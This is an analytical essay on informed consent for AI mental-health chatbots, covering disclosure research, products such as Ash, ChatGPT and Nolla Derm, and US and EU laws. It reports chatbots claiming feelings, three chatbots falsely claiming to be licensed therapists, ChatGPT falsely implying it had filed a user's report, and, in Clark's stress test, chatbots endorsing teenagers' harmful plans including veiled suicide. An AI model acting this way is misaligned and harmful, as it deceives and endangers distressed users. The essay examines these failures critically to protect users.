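People can find a label useful without understanding it. A test of comprehension would take the label away and ask them, "Who can read your messages?" The label's wording would affect how well they understood it. "Shared with service providers" discloses a material fact, but Rosa might think it refers to other computers and still write about her affair. "Our staff can read your messages" is much harder to misunderstand. "You can delete your chats at any time" may be true and still leave people believing that deleting a chat removes what a model learned from it.

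### Reminders during use

Some laws now require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper in which the researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo question whether this helps. People who become attached to a chatbot usually know what it is but become attached anyway. A reminder might also hurt someone who is lonely by pointing out that their only support isn't a person. The researchers raise the possibility of suicidal thoughts, citing the last message of a young person who wanted to join a chatbot in its reality.

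They did not run an experiment, and a single message can't show that a reminder would have caused harm. Their argument about why reminders might not work is more convincing, because it matches what Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found with a banner that stayed on screen throughout the chat.

Campos-Castillo adds that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and believe it won't judge them or gossip. For Rosa, a message every few hours saying "I am not a human" would repeat what she already knows, and might make her more confident that no human will read what she writes. She would learn something new from a reminder that staff can read the conversation.

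A chatbot's own replies can also undermine a notice. *Generative Confidants* (2026) examined transcripts from people who used AI for emotional support. Eight participants' chatbots regularly claimed to have feelings or a presence, in lines such as "I'm so damn proud of you" and "I feel this in my bones". Twelve participants repeatedly read that the AI would be there whenever they wanted to talk. Someone who sees one notice on the first day and then hundreds of messages like these may well believe the messages over the notice.

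### Why one notice at the start may not be enough

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, argue that people in severe distress need more help interpreting an AI than other users. Their first reason is that many people don't see a notice about therapy when they start using a chatbot. In one interview study they cite, none of the participants had first used a chatbot for mental health, and several had started by asking for help with programming. By the time such users write about a divorce or suicidal thoughts, they already trust the chatbot because it was good at something else.

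The second reason is that distress changes how people read. Pendse and colleagues cite clinical research in which distressed people had more trouble taking in and reflecting on new information, and jumped to conclusions more easily from very little. They were also more likely to accept new information as fact and act on it as an instruction, especially if it seemed to come from an authority. Some users see chatbots as an authority. One told interviewers that ChatGPT's advice was "pure science", and others expected that chatbots would soon detect mental illness before the user was aware of it. Maya believes something similar.

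A therapist would normally deal with this by role induction, which means explaining at the outset what they can and can't do, how confidentiality works and what the client should expect. They would then come back to these points as treatment went on. Pendse and colleagues want chatbots to do something similar:

- When a conversation turns to mental health, the chatbot would explain its role and limits, and ask what kind of support the person wants.
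- It would regularly ask whether its approach was helping.
- Users could write down in advance how to recognise when they are in crisis, and whom they would want to turn to.
- They would also have a clear way to report a harmful reply and learn what had gone wrong.

The first reason alone shows that a sign-up notice can miss people, even if distress does not affect how they read. The second is plausible but has less direct support, because most of the clinical studies were not about AI notices, and Pendse and colleagues have not tested their proposals on distressed users. If people in distress struggle to take in new information, a notice that appears during a crisis will also reach them when they are least able to use it. That makes the crisis plan the most promising of these ideas, since a person can write it while they are well.

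Waiting until the conversation turns to mental health has another problem. The chatbot has to recognise the change, and it may miss it for the same reasons it may miss Maya's relapse. The explanation could also come at a bad moment. In the interview studies, some people felt shocked and rejected when an automatic safety measure cut off a conversation, and a long explanation of what the chatbot can't do might feel much the same. A therapy app could avoid some of this by giving the important facts at sign-up and repeating one or two of them on fixed days.

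### Letting an AI do the explaining

A chatbot could also explain the consent form and answer questions about it. In *Inform the uninformed*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) built one called Rumi and compared it with an ordinary online form. The form was for a survey about problematic social media use that the researchers had set up for the study. Rumi took people through the same text section by section, invited questions twice, and then asked for their consent.

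The researchers randomly assigned participants to use Rumi or read the form, and analysed 238 of them, half in each group. They measured understanding with multiple-choice questions that required some thought, such as what to do if you wanted to withdraw. People who used Rumi got 61% right, compared with 46% for those who read the form. To check whether people had paid attention, the researchers also hid two odd phrases in the text, about an orange cat and a blue background. Rumi's users scored 0.76 out of 2 on average for remembering the colours, compared with 0.51 for the form's readers. Only 26 people in the whole study remembered both.

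This is one of the few studies to measure comprehension, and 15 percentage points is a worthwhile gain. But people spent an average of 7.75 minutes with Rumi and 1.24 minutes with the form, so the extra time may explain much of the gain. A form that appeared one section at a time and asked a question after each might have worked as well. Xiao and colleagues set out to test the whole package, so they can't say which part helped. Even with Rumi, people got about two in five answers wrong, and the survey they were consenting to was much simpler than a course of therapy.

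Rumi's users asked 449 questions, and it answered 389 of them from a set of answers prepared in advance. The researchers worried that a freely generated answer might be false, so they wrote more than 200 questions and answers, used GPT-3 to produce alternative wordings, and checked every one by hand. A therapy company that simply let a current language model answer questions about its own service would lack that safeguard.

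An AI that explains itself could therefore create misplaced trust. Rumi's users were more confident than the other group that the researchers would handle their data properly (5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.92), although the consent text was the same for both. Some of this extra confidence may be justified, since people who had understood more might have had better reasons for it. But Xiao and colleagues also suggest that Rumi's human-like manner built rapport. Participants described it as friendly, and one asked whether it slept. Trust based on that rapport could be misplaced, because a friendly manner is not evidence that data are safe.

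An AI can also give wrong information about itself. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who believed that ChatGPT had drawn him into delusions about saving the world. He tried to report this to OpenAI through the chatbot, which gave him the false impression that it had filed a report. Someone who asks a therapy chatbot "Can anyone read this?" could likewise get a confident but wrong answer while deciding what to write.

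More explanation does not reliably make people more careful. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites one study of clinical decision support in which fuller explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, and another in which explanations could make people rely more on incorrect recommendations. Pendse and colleagues worry that extra detail makes an AI's output look more valid. They cite a review that found that fewer than 1% of papers on explaining AI had tested their explanations on people.

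*Is Consent-GPT valid?*, a newer study of AI in surgical consent, found that members of the public generally agreed that consent was valid when an AI system had helped to obtain it, though less strongly than when a human clinician had obtained it alone. The paper also cites early research in which AI support may have improved patients' understanding. Public judgments of validity are attitudes, and patients could approve of the consent process without having understood the operation.

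A language model could still help put a long form into plain English, as long as a person checks the new version against the original and tests it on readers. An app would be safer if its chatbot only displayed fixed, checked answers to the most important questions, such as who can read the messages.

### Whether demystifying AI costs people help

Tully and colleagues warn that explaining how AI works may make it seem less magical and so make people less willing to use it. They say government efforts to educate the public about AI could have the same effect. If they are right, an honest notice might lead some people to turn down a chatbot that would have helped them.

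The evidence for this is indirect, because Tully and colleagues did not teach anyone about AI. They think it is hard to change people's knowledge of AI much in a short time. The effect may also depend on the task, as it did in their last study. For example, an explanation might make patients more willing to let an app track their sleep but less willing to let it counsel them.

There is good reason to worry that notices will drive users away. Pendse and colleagues describe people in intense distress who turned to chatbots because they could not find or afford anything else. If a notice puts such people off, they may get no help at all. Any extra step before treatment also tends to make more people drop out. A notice can also replace one mistake with another, if a patient who reads about next-word prediction concludes that the exercises are worthless.

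If people change their minds when they learn a material fact, their earlier acceptance depended on not knowing it. Suppose Maya reads that the chatbot misses some relapses and decides to wait for a human therapist. The clinic loses a user, but it avoids treating someone who would not have agreed if she had understood this limitation. Counting her refusal as a failure of the notice assumes that notices are meant to get people to sign up.

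Which view is right depends on why a person declines. Maya's refusal is what informed consent is meant to allow. Another patient might lose interest because the chatbot no longer seems exciting, even though he expects the same benefits and risks as before. He is entitled to refuse, but the explanation has led him to give up some help without correcting anything that mattered to his decision. A clinic could find out how common each case is by asking people why they declined.

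The loss of users may also be small. In Christopher and colleagues' study, correcting people's ideas about a clinical trial did not clearly make them less willing to join it. However, the trial was hypothetical, and an explanation may do more to discourage people who think of an AI as magical. Even if honest notices do drive away people with nowhere else to go, the clinic can't justify leaving out a major risk. It could instead offer those people a phone call with a nurse, or make the chatbot better at recognising when someone is getting worse.

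### A sample notice

The two notices below are illustrations for an invented therapy chatbot. Nobody has tested them, and the figures are made up. The first is the bare version:

> You are chatting with an AI.

The second tries to correct the four ideas that people most need to give up, namely that the AI is magic, a genie, a robot or a system that looks up answers:

> A computer program writes the replies in this course, and no therapist checks them before you see them. The program can only use what you type to assess how you are. In our tests, it missed 1 in 10 people who were getting worse. If you feel worse, call the clinic without waiting for the program to detect it. Our company gives the program instructions, which can override what you ask for, and we have limited it to mood exercises. The program has no fixed script, and its replies can be unfair or agree with you when they should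 not. It puts together likely wording instead of looking up finished answers, so a reply can sound certain and be wrong. Ask a pharmacist before you change a medicine. Our staff can read your messages. The clinic is responsible for this course, and you can ask it for the trial results or for a human therapist. The wait for a therapist is about 12 weeks.

The paragraph about missed cases is for people like Maya. It includes a rate for the error that matters to her and what to do about it, because "can make mistakes" would not change her belief. The company's instructions are there for George. The sentences about staff and the script are in the same paragraph because people who picture a robot, as Rosa does, may assume that no human is involved. If the chatbot could search the web, the paragraph about looking things up would have to change.

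The notice calls the chatbot "the program" and never uses "I", to avoid presenting it as a character with feelings. The chatbot's replies would have to follow the same rule, or they would contradict the notice within a day. The company could show the sentence about staff again in the second and fourth weeks, when some people will have forgotten it.

Any of this could fail. "No therapist checks them first" might make Rosa surer that nobody reads her messages at all, and Maya might assume that she will be among the nine in ten. A member of the clinic's staff could find out by asking the two teach-back questions below. George could answer both correctly and go on thinking of the chatbot as a genie, which would do him little harm. Maya and Rosa could not answer them correctly without giving up the belief that matters:

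1. Suppose you become much more depressed in the third week. What will the program do, and what will you do?
2. Suppose you want to write about something you have never told anyone. Who might read it?

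## Consent in AI services already in use, and the rules that govern it

The App Store listing for Ash, a mental health chatbot, includes a warning that it "sometimes makes things up", but not how often it does so or how often it fails to notice that someone is in danger. Users of the chatbots below can usually find out that they are dealing with an AI. It is much harder to find out how often it fails at the task they want help with, and none of the laws compared below requires a company to tell them.

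### Koko's AI-assisted replies

Koko let people in distress post about a problem and get a reply from another user. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. The user replying could have the model draft a reply, then edit it or send it unchanged. People rated these replies more highly than ones that humans wrote alone, and response times halved. But Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work". Koko soon dropped the feature.

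Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without asking them. Morris answered that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it. He said the replies carried a note that they were "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". This is hard to reconcile with his first announcement, which described people learning about the bot's role later.

Only the helper opted in to using the model. The person in distress saw the note when the reply arrived, after describing the problem. Some may have thought "Koko Bot" was a tool that corrects spelling. People who post to a peer-support service are asking to hear from a person, so the source of the reply is a large part of what they are agreeing to.

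### Ash, the chatbot that isn't a therapist

Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, set out its disclosure principles in slides that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published. These principles include stating clearly that Ash is an AI, has no professional licence and doesn't replace psychotherapy. In one sample conversation, a user asks whether Ash can "basically act like a therapist", and it replies, "I'm not a therapist!" The correction is well timed because it comes just as the user reveals the mistake. But Slingshot chose the example, so it may not be typical.

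Slingshot's marketing gives a different impression. ClearHealthCosts, a news site about medical prices, reports that the company launched Ash in July 2025 as "the first AI designed for therapy". In Ash's App Store listing, Slingshot promises "professional guidance" and the therapeutic style each user needs. The statement that Ash is not a replacement for medical treatment comes at the end, after the testimonials. Khawaja and Bélisle-Pipon described the same mix of therapeutic claims and disclaimers on Woebot's website.

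Ash also has a person's name and writes as if it had feelings. In the slides, it tells a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder, "I can sense some of the stress you're feeling", though it had only the user's typed words to go on. Slingshot presented the exchange as an example of caution, and asking about the person's situation before giving advice probably is cautious. But the wording would encourage Maya's belief that a chatbot can sense a relapse. Two App Store reviewers had very different ideas of what Ash could notice. One wrote that it "feels sentient at times", while the other complained that it couldn't read tone or body language.

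Under its January 2024 terms, which it may have since replaced, Slingshot AI (2024) treats people as having accepted if they click a button or simply use its app, Ash. The company can change the terms without prior notice, and anyone who keeps using Ash accepts the new ones. Users also give up the right to sue in court and agree to arbitration instead. Someone who opens the app to talk about a bad day may not know that they are agreeing to anything, and even Millum and Bromwich's undemanding account of consent requires them to know this.

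The App Store listing for Slingshot AI's app tells people to speak "with the confidence that your chats are secure and anonymous". The company's *Privacy Policy* (2024) says that it replaces users' names with codes but keeps the key that links codes to people, which authorised staff can use. Most people would not call information anonymous if the company holding it can work out whose it is. The policy is more than two years older than the listing, so the practice may have changed.

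Frederic Reamer, an emeritus professor of social work who has served as an expert witness, told ClearHealthCosts that a judge could order a platform to hand over a user's conversations and restore the names removed from them. He is not a lawyer, but his account agrees with Sam Altman's warning about ChatGPT.

According to the listing, 91% of people who talk to Ash a few times a week or more made progress towards their goals or met them. That figure leaves out anyone who gave up because Ash wasn't helping. ClearHealthCosts describes a ten-week study of 300 users, run with researchers at New York University, in which anxiety, depression and loneliness improved. The study had no control group, and people often look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved in that time anyway.

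Another chatbot, Therabot, built by a team at Dartmouth College, has been tested in a better trial. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that the trial was randomised and that, after eight weeks, Therabot's users had meaningfully lower symptoms than people who didn't use it. A human monitored every interaction and stepped in if a reply was harmful. Someone who has heard that "AI therapy works" may be thinking of that trial, but it tested a different chatbot, with human monitoring that an ordinary app may not have.

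### ChatGPT as a confidant

OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy, but people use it that way. Steptoe, a law firm, cites OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Some may have accepted its terms intending to use it for something else, and nobody asks them to agree again when they start to confide in it.

OpenAI discloses that ChatGPT is an AI and can be wrong, but that wouldn't tell a distressed person how well ChatGPT recognises a crisis. In the slides for the FDA, Slingshot shows an unnamed general AI system answering someone who has just lost a job and a partner and asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The system sympathises, then gives the building's name and height. Slingshot was using the comparison to advertise its own product, but the example shows the kind of failure a user would want to know about.

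Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She had a therapist, so a shortage of therapists can't explain why she turned to ChatGPT. Some people may prefer a chatbot because they expect it not to alert anyone. Telling them that it won't might not put them off, because this is part of what attracts them, even though it is also a danger.

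Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

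The states have yet to prove these allegations. The most important one for consent is about how OpenAI presented the product. If the company led people to think ChatGPT was safer than it knew it to be, it would be partly responsible for their misunderstanding, and Millum and Bromwich would count that as a failure of disclosure. If users got the idea from films or friends, OpenAI's duty to correct it would depend on what the company knew about their beliefs.

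### Ten chatbots and a teenager's bad ideas

Few services disclose whether their chatbots will support a teenager's harmful or unwise plans. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested this in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support two such plans from each teenager. He pressed the chatbots to take a clear position and counted only explicit support. The table gives the number of chatbots that supported each plan.

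| Plan | Chatbots in favour, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A depressed girl stays in her room for a month, talking to no human | 9 |
| A boy in a manic episode drops out of school | 4 |
| The depressed girl joins her AI friends "in eternity" | 3 |
| A 14-year-old boy dates a 24-year-old teacher | 3 |
| The same boy takes a knife to school | 1 |
| The boy in a manic episode tries cocaine | 0 |

Clark reports 19 endorsements in 60 chances, though the figures in his tables add up to 20. Either way, the chatbots supported about a third of the plans. They all responded immediately to explicit talk of suicide. But the three that welcomed "eternity" may not have recognised it as a euphemism for suicide, and a parent would want to know about that weakness.

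Clark began by asking each chatbot whether it was a real therapist. Three falsely claimed to be licensed therapists: two characters on Character.AI, a site for role-play with invented personas, and a companion app called Nomi. A chatbot's honesty on this question was a poor guide to how safe its later replies would be. One of the Character.AI characters supported only one plan and Nomi supported five, while the Earkick panda, which accurately described itself as an AI, supported three.

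The test was small. One researcher chose the chatbots, wrote the scenarios and scored the replies, and companies have since updated their models. Its figures therefore shouldn't go into a notice for a current app. But a company could run the same kind of test on each new version and publish the results. This would take little time, at 15 to 30 minutes per conversation.

Earkick's history also shows how users' ideas can end up in marketing. Shastri reports that the company at first avoided calling its panda a therapist. When users began using the word in reviews, Earkick adopted it so that the app would appear in searches, and so repeated their mistaken comparison to new users. Its website later offered an "empathetic AI counselor", and then, in September 2025, a "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive maintained that the app doesn't diagnose anyone and was never meant to prevent suicide.

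ClearHealthCosts reports that Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot unlawfully presented itself as a licensed medical professional.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), adults can use an app called Nolla Derm to get creams and other topical treatments without an office visit. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured medical information to choose from preapproved treatments. It cannot prescribe pills, and the service doesn't cover severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

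A doctor's part in the process shrinks in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

The correct answer to "Does a doctor check this?" therefore changes during the year, from "yes" to "afterwards" and finally to "perhaps never". A friend who joined in the first stage could truthfully recommend the app as doctor-approved to someone who joins in the third. The phrase "physician oversight" fits all three stages, so a patient learns very little from it about their own prescription. The app should describe the stage the patient is in.

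Nolla's AI chooses from a fixed list, so a patient who thinks of it as a robot following a protocol is closer to the truth than one who pictures a genie that will prescribe whatever they ask for.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. This is much closer to a useful error rate than Ash's warning is. If that rate held in the second stage, clinicians would disagree with fewer than 20 of 500 first prescriptions, though a patient could already have started the treatment before a doctor objected. A patient would also want to know how many people's skin improved and how many had a bad reaction, which the agreement rate doesn't measure.

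Utah made some of the choices about responsibility and data for Nolla's patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from selling user data and from using its terms to exclude or limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Nolla may share data with technical providers, pharmacies, treating clinicians, auditors and courts, and with others if the patient explicitly consents. It also had to submit its user terms to the state before launch. An acne patient keeps these protections even without reading Nolla's terms, whereas an Ash user may give them up by opening the app.

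The state's involvement could itself mislead people. News coverage describes the pilot as having regulatory approval, but the agreement specifies that Utah is only relaxing certain rules and does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. Nolla may not imply otherwise in its advertising, although it may state facts. That restriction is sensible because official backing can affect trust. *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth* (Ryan, Hogg and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 21 health app users, identified endorsement by health professionals or regulators as one influence on trust. A patient who reads "Utah approves" may still assume that the state has tested the AI.

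Doctors had objected strongly to an earlier pilot, in which an AI from a company called Doctronic renewed existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state hadn't consulted it and urged it to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter that 11 of the board's 14 members signed. Nolla worked with the board before launching. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that federal questions remain, including whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review, because a state can't waive federal law.

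### The three current services and the five facts

The table compares the public documents and statements described above with the five material facts. Many users will have read none of them.

| Material fact | Ash | ChatGPT | Nolla Derm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the reply | An AI, though the marketing suggests professional help | An AI | An AI choosing from approved treatments; the doctor's part varies by stage |
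| How often it errs | "Sometimes" | No rate for emotional support | Clinicians disagreed with fewer than 4% of recommendations |
| Who sees the data | "Anonymous" in the listing; traceable by staff in the 2024 policy | The company may train on chats unless the user opts out | Listed recipients only; no sale |
| Who is answerable | The company, within limits and through arbitration | Lawsuits are testing this | The company, which may not disclaim liability for harm |
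| What evidence shows that it helps | Improvement in a study with no control group | No trial of it as therapy cited by the company | Clinicians' agreement, but no results for patients' skin |

Nolla does best, partly because its job is narrow. It is much easier to count how often doctors agree with a choice of acne cream than how often a conversation about a divorce goes wrong, though Clark's test shows that at least some of those failures can be measured.

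### Refusing a better diagnosis

People can also lose out by expecting too little of AI. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

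Suppose a woman has had unexplained fevers for months, and her clinic offers to run her case through such a system. She pictures a robot reading from a script, assumes it can only recognise common illnesses, and says no. Her refusal stands, but what she turned down is very different from what the clinic offered. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would have strengthened her false belief without telling her what she most needed to know, which is how often a doctor gets such cases wrong.

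An AI's error rate is hard to judge without the error rate of the alternative. In the hard cases, the AI was wrong about one time in six and the physicians nearly two times in three, so a patient told only the AI's rate would probably find it more alarming than a patient told both. The clinic should also explain that these were simulations, in which nobody had to examine a patient or notice what she left out, and that a specialist would probably have done better than a generalist. The results don't carry over to therapy, so they give Maya no reason to trust a chatbot to catch a relapse.

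### What the law requires

The table compares five rules, all of them in force in December 2026. None requires any evidence that the user has understood.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Notice | Consent | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of AI that interacts directly with people | That it is an AI, unless this is obvious | Not required | August 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | That it is an AI, if a reasonable person could think it human; known minors also get reminders every three hours | Not required | January 2026 |
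| California AB 3030 | Health providers that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters | That AI generated the message, and how to reach a human | Not required | January 2025 |
| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | That it is an AI: before use, after a week away and whenever the user asks | Not required for the chatbot's help | May 2025 |
| Illinois's therapy law | Anyone offering AI therapy, and therapists who use AI | That a therapist will use AI on recorded or transcribed sessions, and for what purpose | Required for that use; AI may not provide therapy itself | August 2025 |

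The notices mostly concern one material fact, which is what produces the reply. Tests suggest that stating this fact changes little when people already know it. Article 50 doesn't require the notice when the fact is obvious to a reasonably observant person, so Maya, George and Rosa might not get one.

Besides requiring notices, some of the laws include protections that don't depend on what the user understands. SB 243 requires operators to keep a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to publish details of it. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's summary of state laws lists a ban on selling data among HB 452's protections.

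Under a large exception in AB 3030, a message needs no notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The legislature presumably reasoned that the professional then takes responsibility. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026) argues for stricter disclosure, because an AI's judgment is itself a material fact once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. US courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's participation as important to patients' choices. By the paper's argument, Nolla's first 100 patients should know that an AI chose their treatment, even though a doctor approved it, but they would not need a technical explanation.

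Illinois has the most demanding consent standard. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a general intake form that mentions AI among unrelated material is not enough there. The patient must learn about the specific tool and its purpose. But the same law bans AI from providing therapy, so this standard applies when a human therapist uses AI as an aid. Travis Gilly also points out that the law leaves out physicians, so it covers a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. A patient has the same reasons to want the information from both.

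People who can't get AI therapy from a specialised app may turn to a general chatbot. Shastri notes that many state laws don't cover products like ChatGPT, which their makers don't market for therapy. People in Illinois who download Ash see a message blaming "misguided legislation" and asking them to email their legislators. Earkick stayed available there because its chief executive found the law unclear. Slingshot, which makes Ash, also told British users in January 2026 that it would withdraw the app over regulatory concerns (Aguilar, 2026). None of these sources shows how many users then moved to a general chatbot.

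All five rules are mainly meant to protect people who might trust an AI too much or mistake it for a human. None requires anyone to tell the woman with the fevers that an AI might diagnose her better than a doctor would.

### Whether consent can carry the weight

Some writers think improving consent is the wrong priority. Dutta Roy (2026), in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, argues that standard medical ethics assumes a clinician, a competent patient and a defined treatment with known risks. The essay's main example is Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI persona. A 14-year-old who clicks through terms of service has consented only formally. Dutta Roy argues that by then the company had made the decisions that mattered, including allowing romantic personas, aiming for long sessions and launching without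 crisis detection.

This argument is strong, and adults are in a similar position in one respect. Maya can accept or refuse a chatbot, but she can't choose one that is better at spotting a relapse if nobody has built it. She also can't check the company's testing herself. Asking her to consent to a badly designed product would shift the company's responsibility onto her. Fortune (2025) describes how the founder Joe Braidwood closed his therapy app, Yara, because he decided it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. Closing it protected people whom a warning might not have reached.

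Dutta Roy wants regulators to classify chatbots by what they do, from journaling to therapy-like treatment, and to require more evidence and oversight for higher-stakes uses. According to Steptoe, the FDA has authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

The Setzer case is less useful for judging how well consent can protect adults, because a child's consent would be doubtful however good the notice was. The essay also calls for adults to be told that they are talking to a machine and how the company will protect their data from other uses. So even a writer who wants something other than "better consent flows" still gives consent a role.

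Product rules and consent deal with different problems. No sensible adult would want a chatbot that praises a plan to join it "in eternity", so a regulator can require companies to test for such replies and fix them without asking each user. But two people with the same symptoms could reasonably differ on whether to see a chatbot now or wait 12 weeks for a human therapist, and a rule that removes the chatbot makes that choice for both. Nicholas Jacobson, whose laboratory developed Therabot, complained to Shastri that Illinois offers no clear way to show that an app is safe and effective. Supporters of the Illinois law reply that a bot does not solve a shortage of therapists for people with serious problems.

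Good product rules can also reduce how much a user has to understand. A chatbot tested by independent reviewers would come closer to meeting Sreenivasan's condition for accepting consent from people who don't understand the risks. But the review has to have consequences. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates technology for families, judged the overall risk of Wysa's consumer mental health app "unacceptable", yet Wysa's terms let anyone aged 13 or over use it.

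I would put product rules first where a failure could kill someone, because a notice is too weak a protection against that. But product rules can't cover everything a particular person might object to. A regulator could stop a company from selling Rosa's messages without knowing that she would object to a single employee reading about her affair. Whether to accept that is her decision, and she needs to know that an employee can read her messages to make it.
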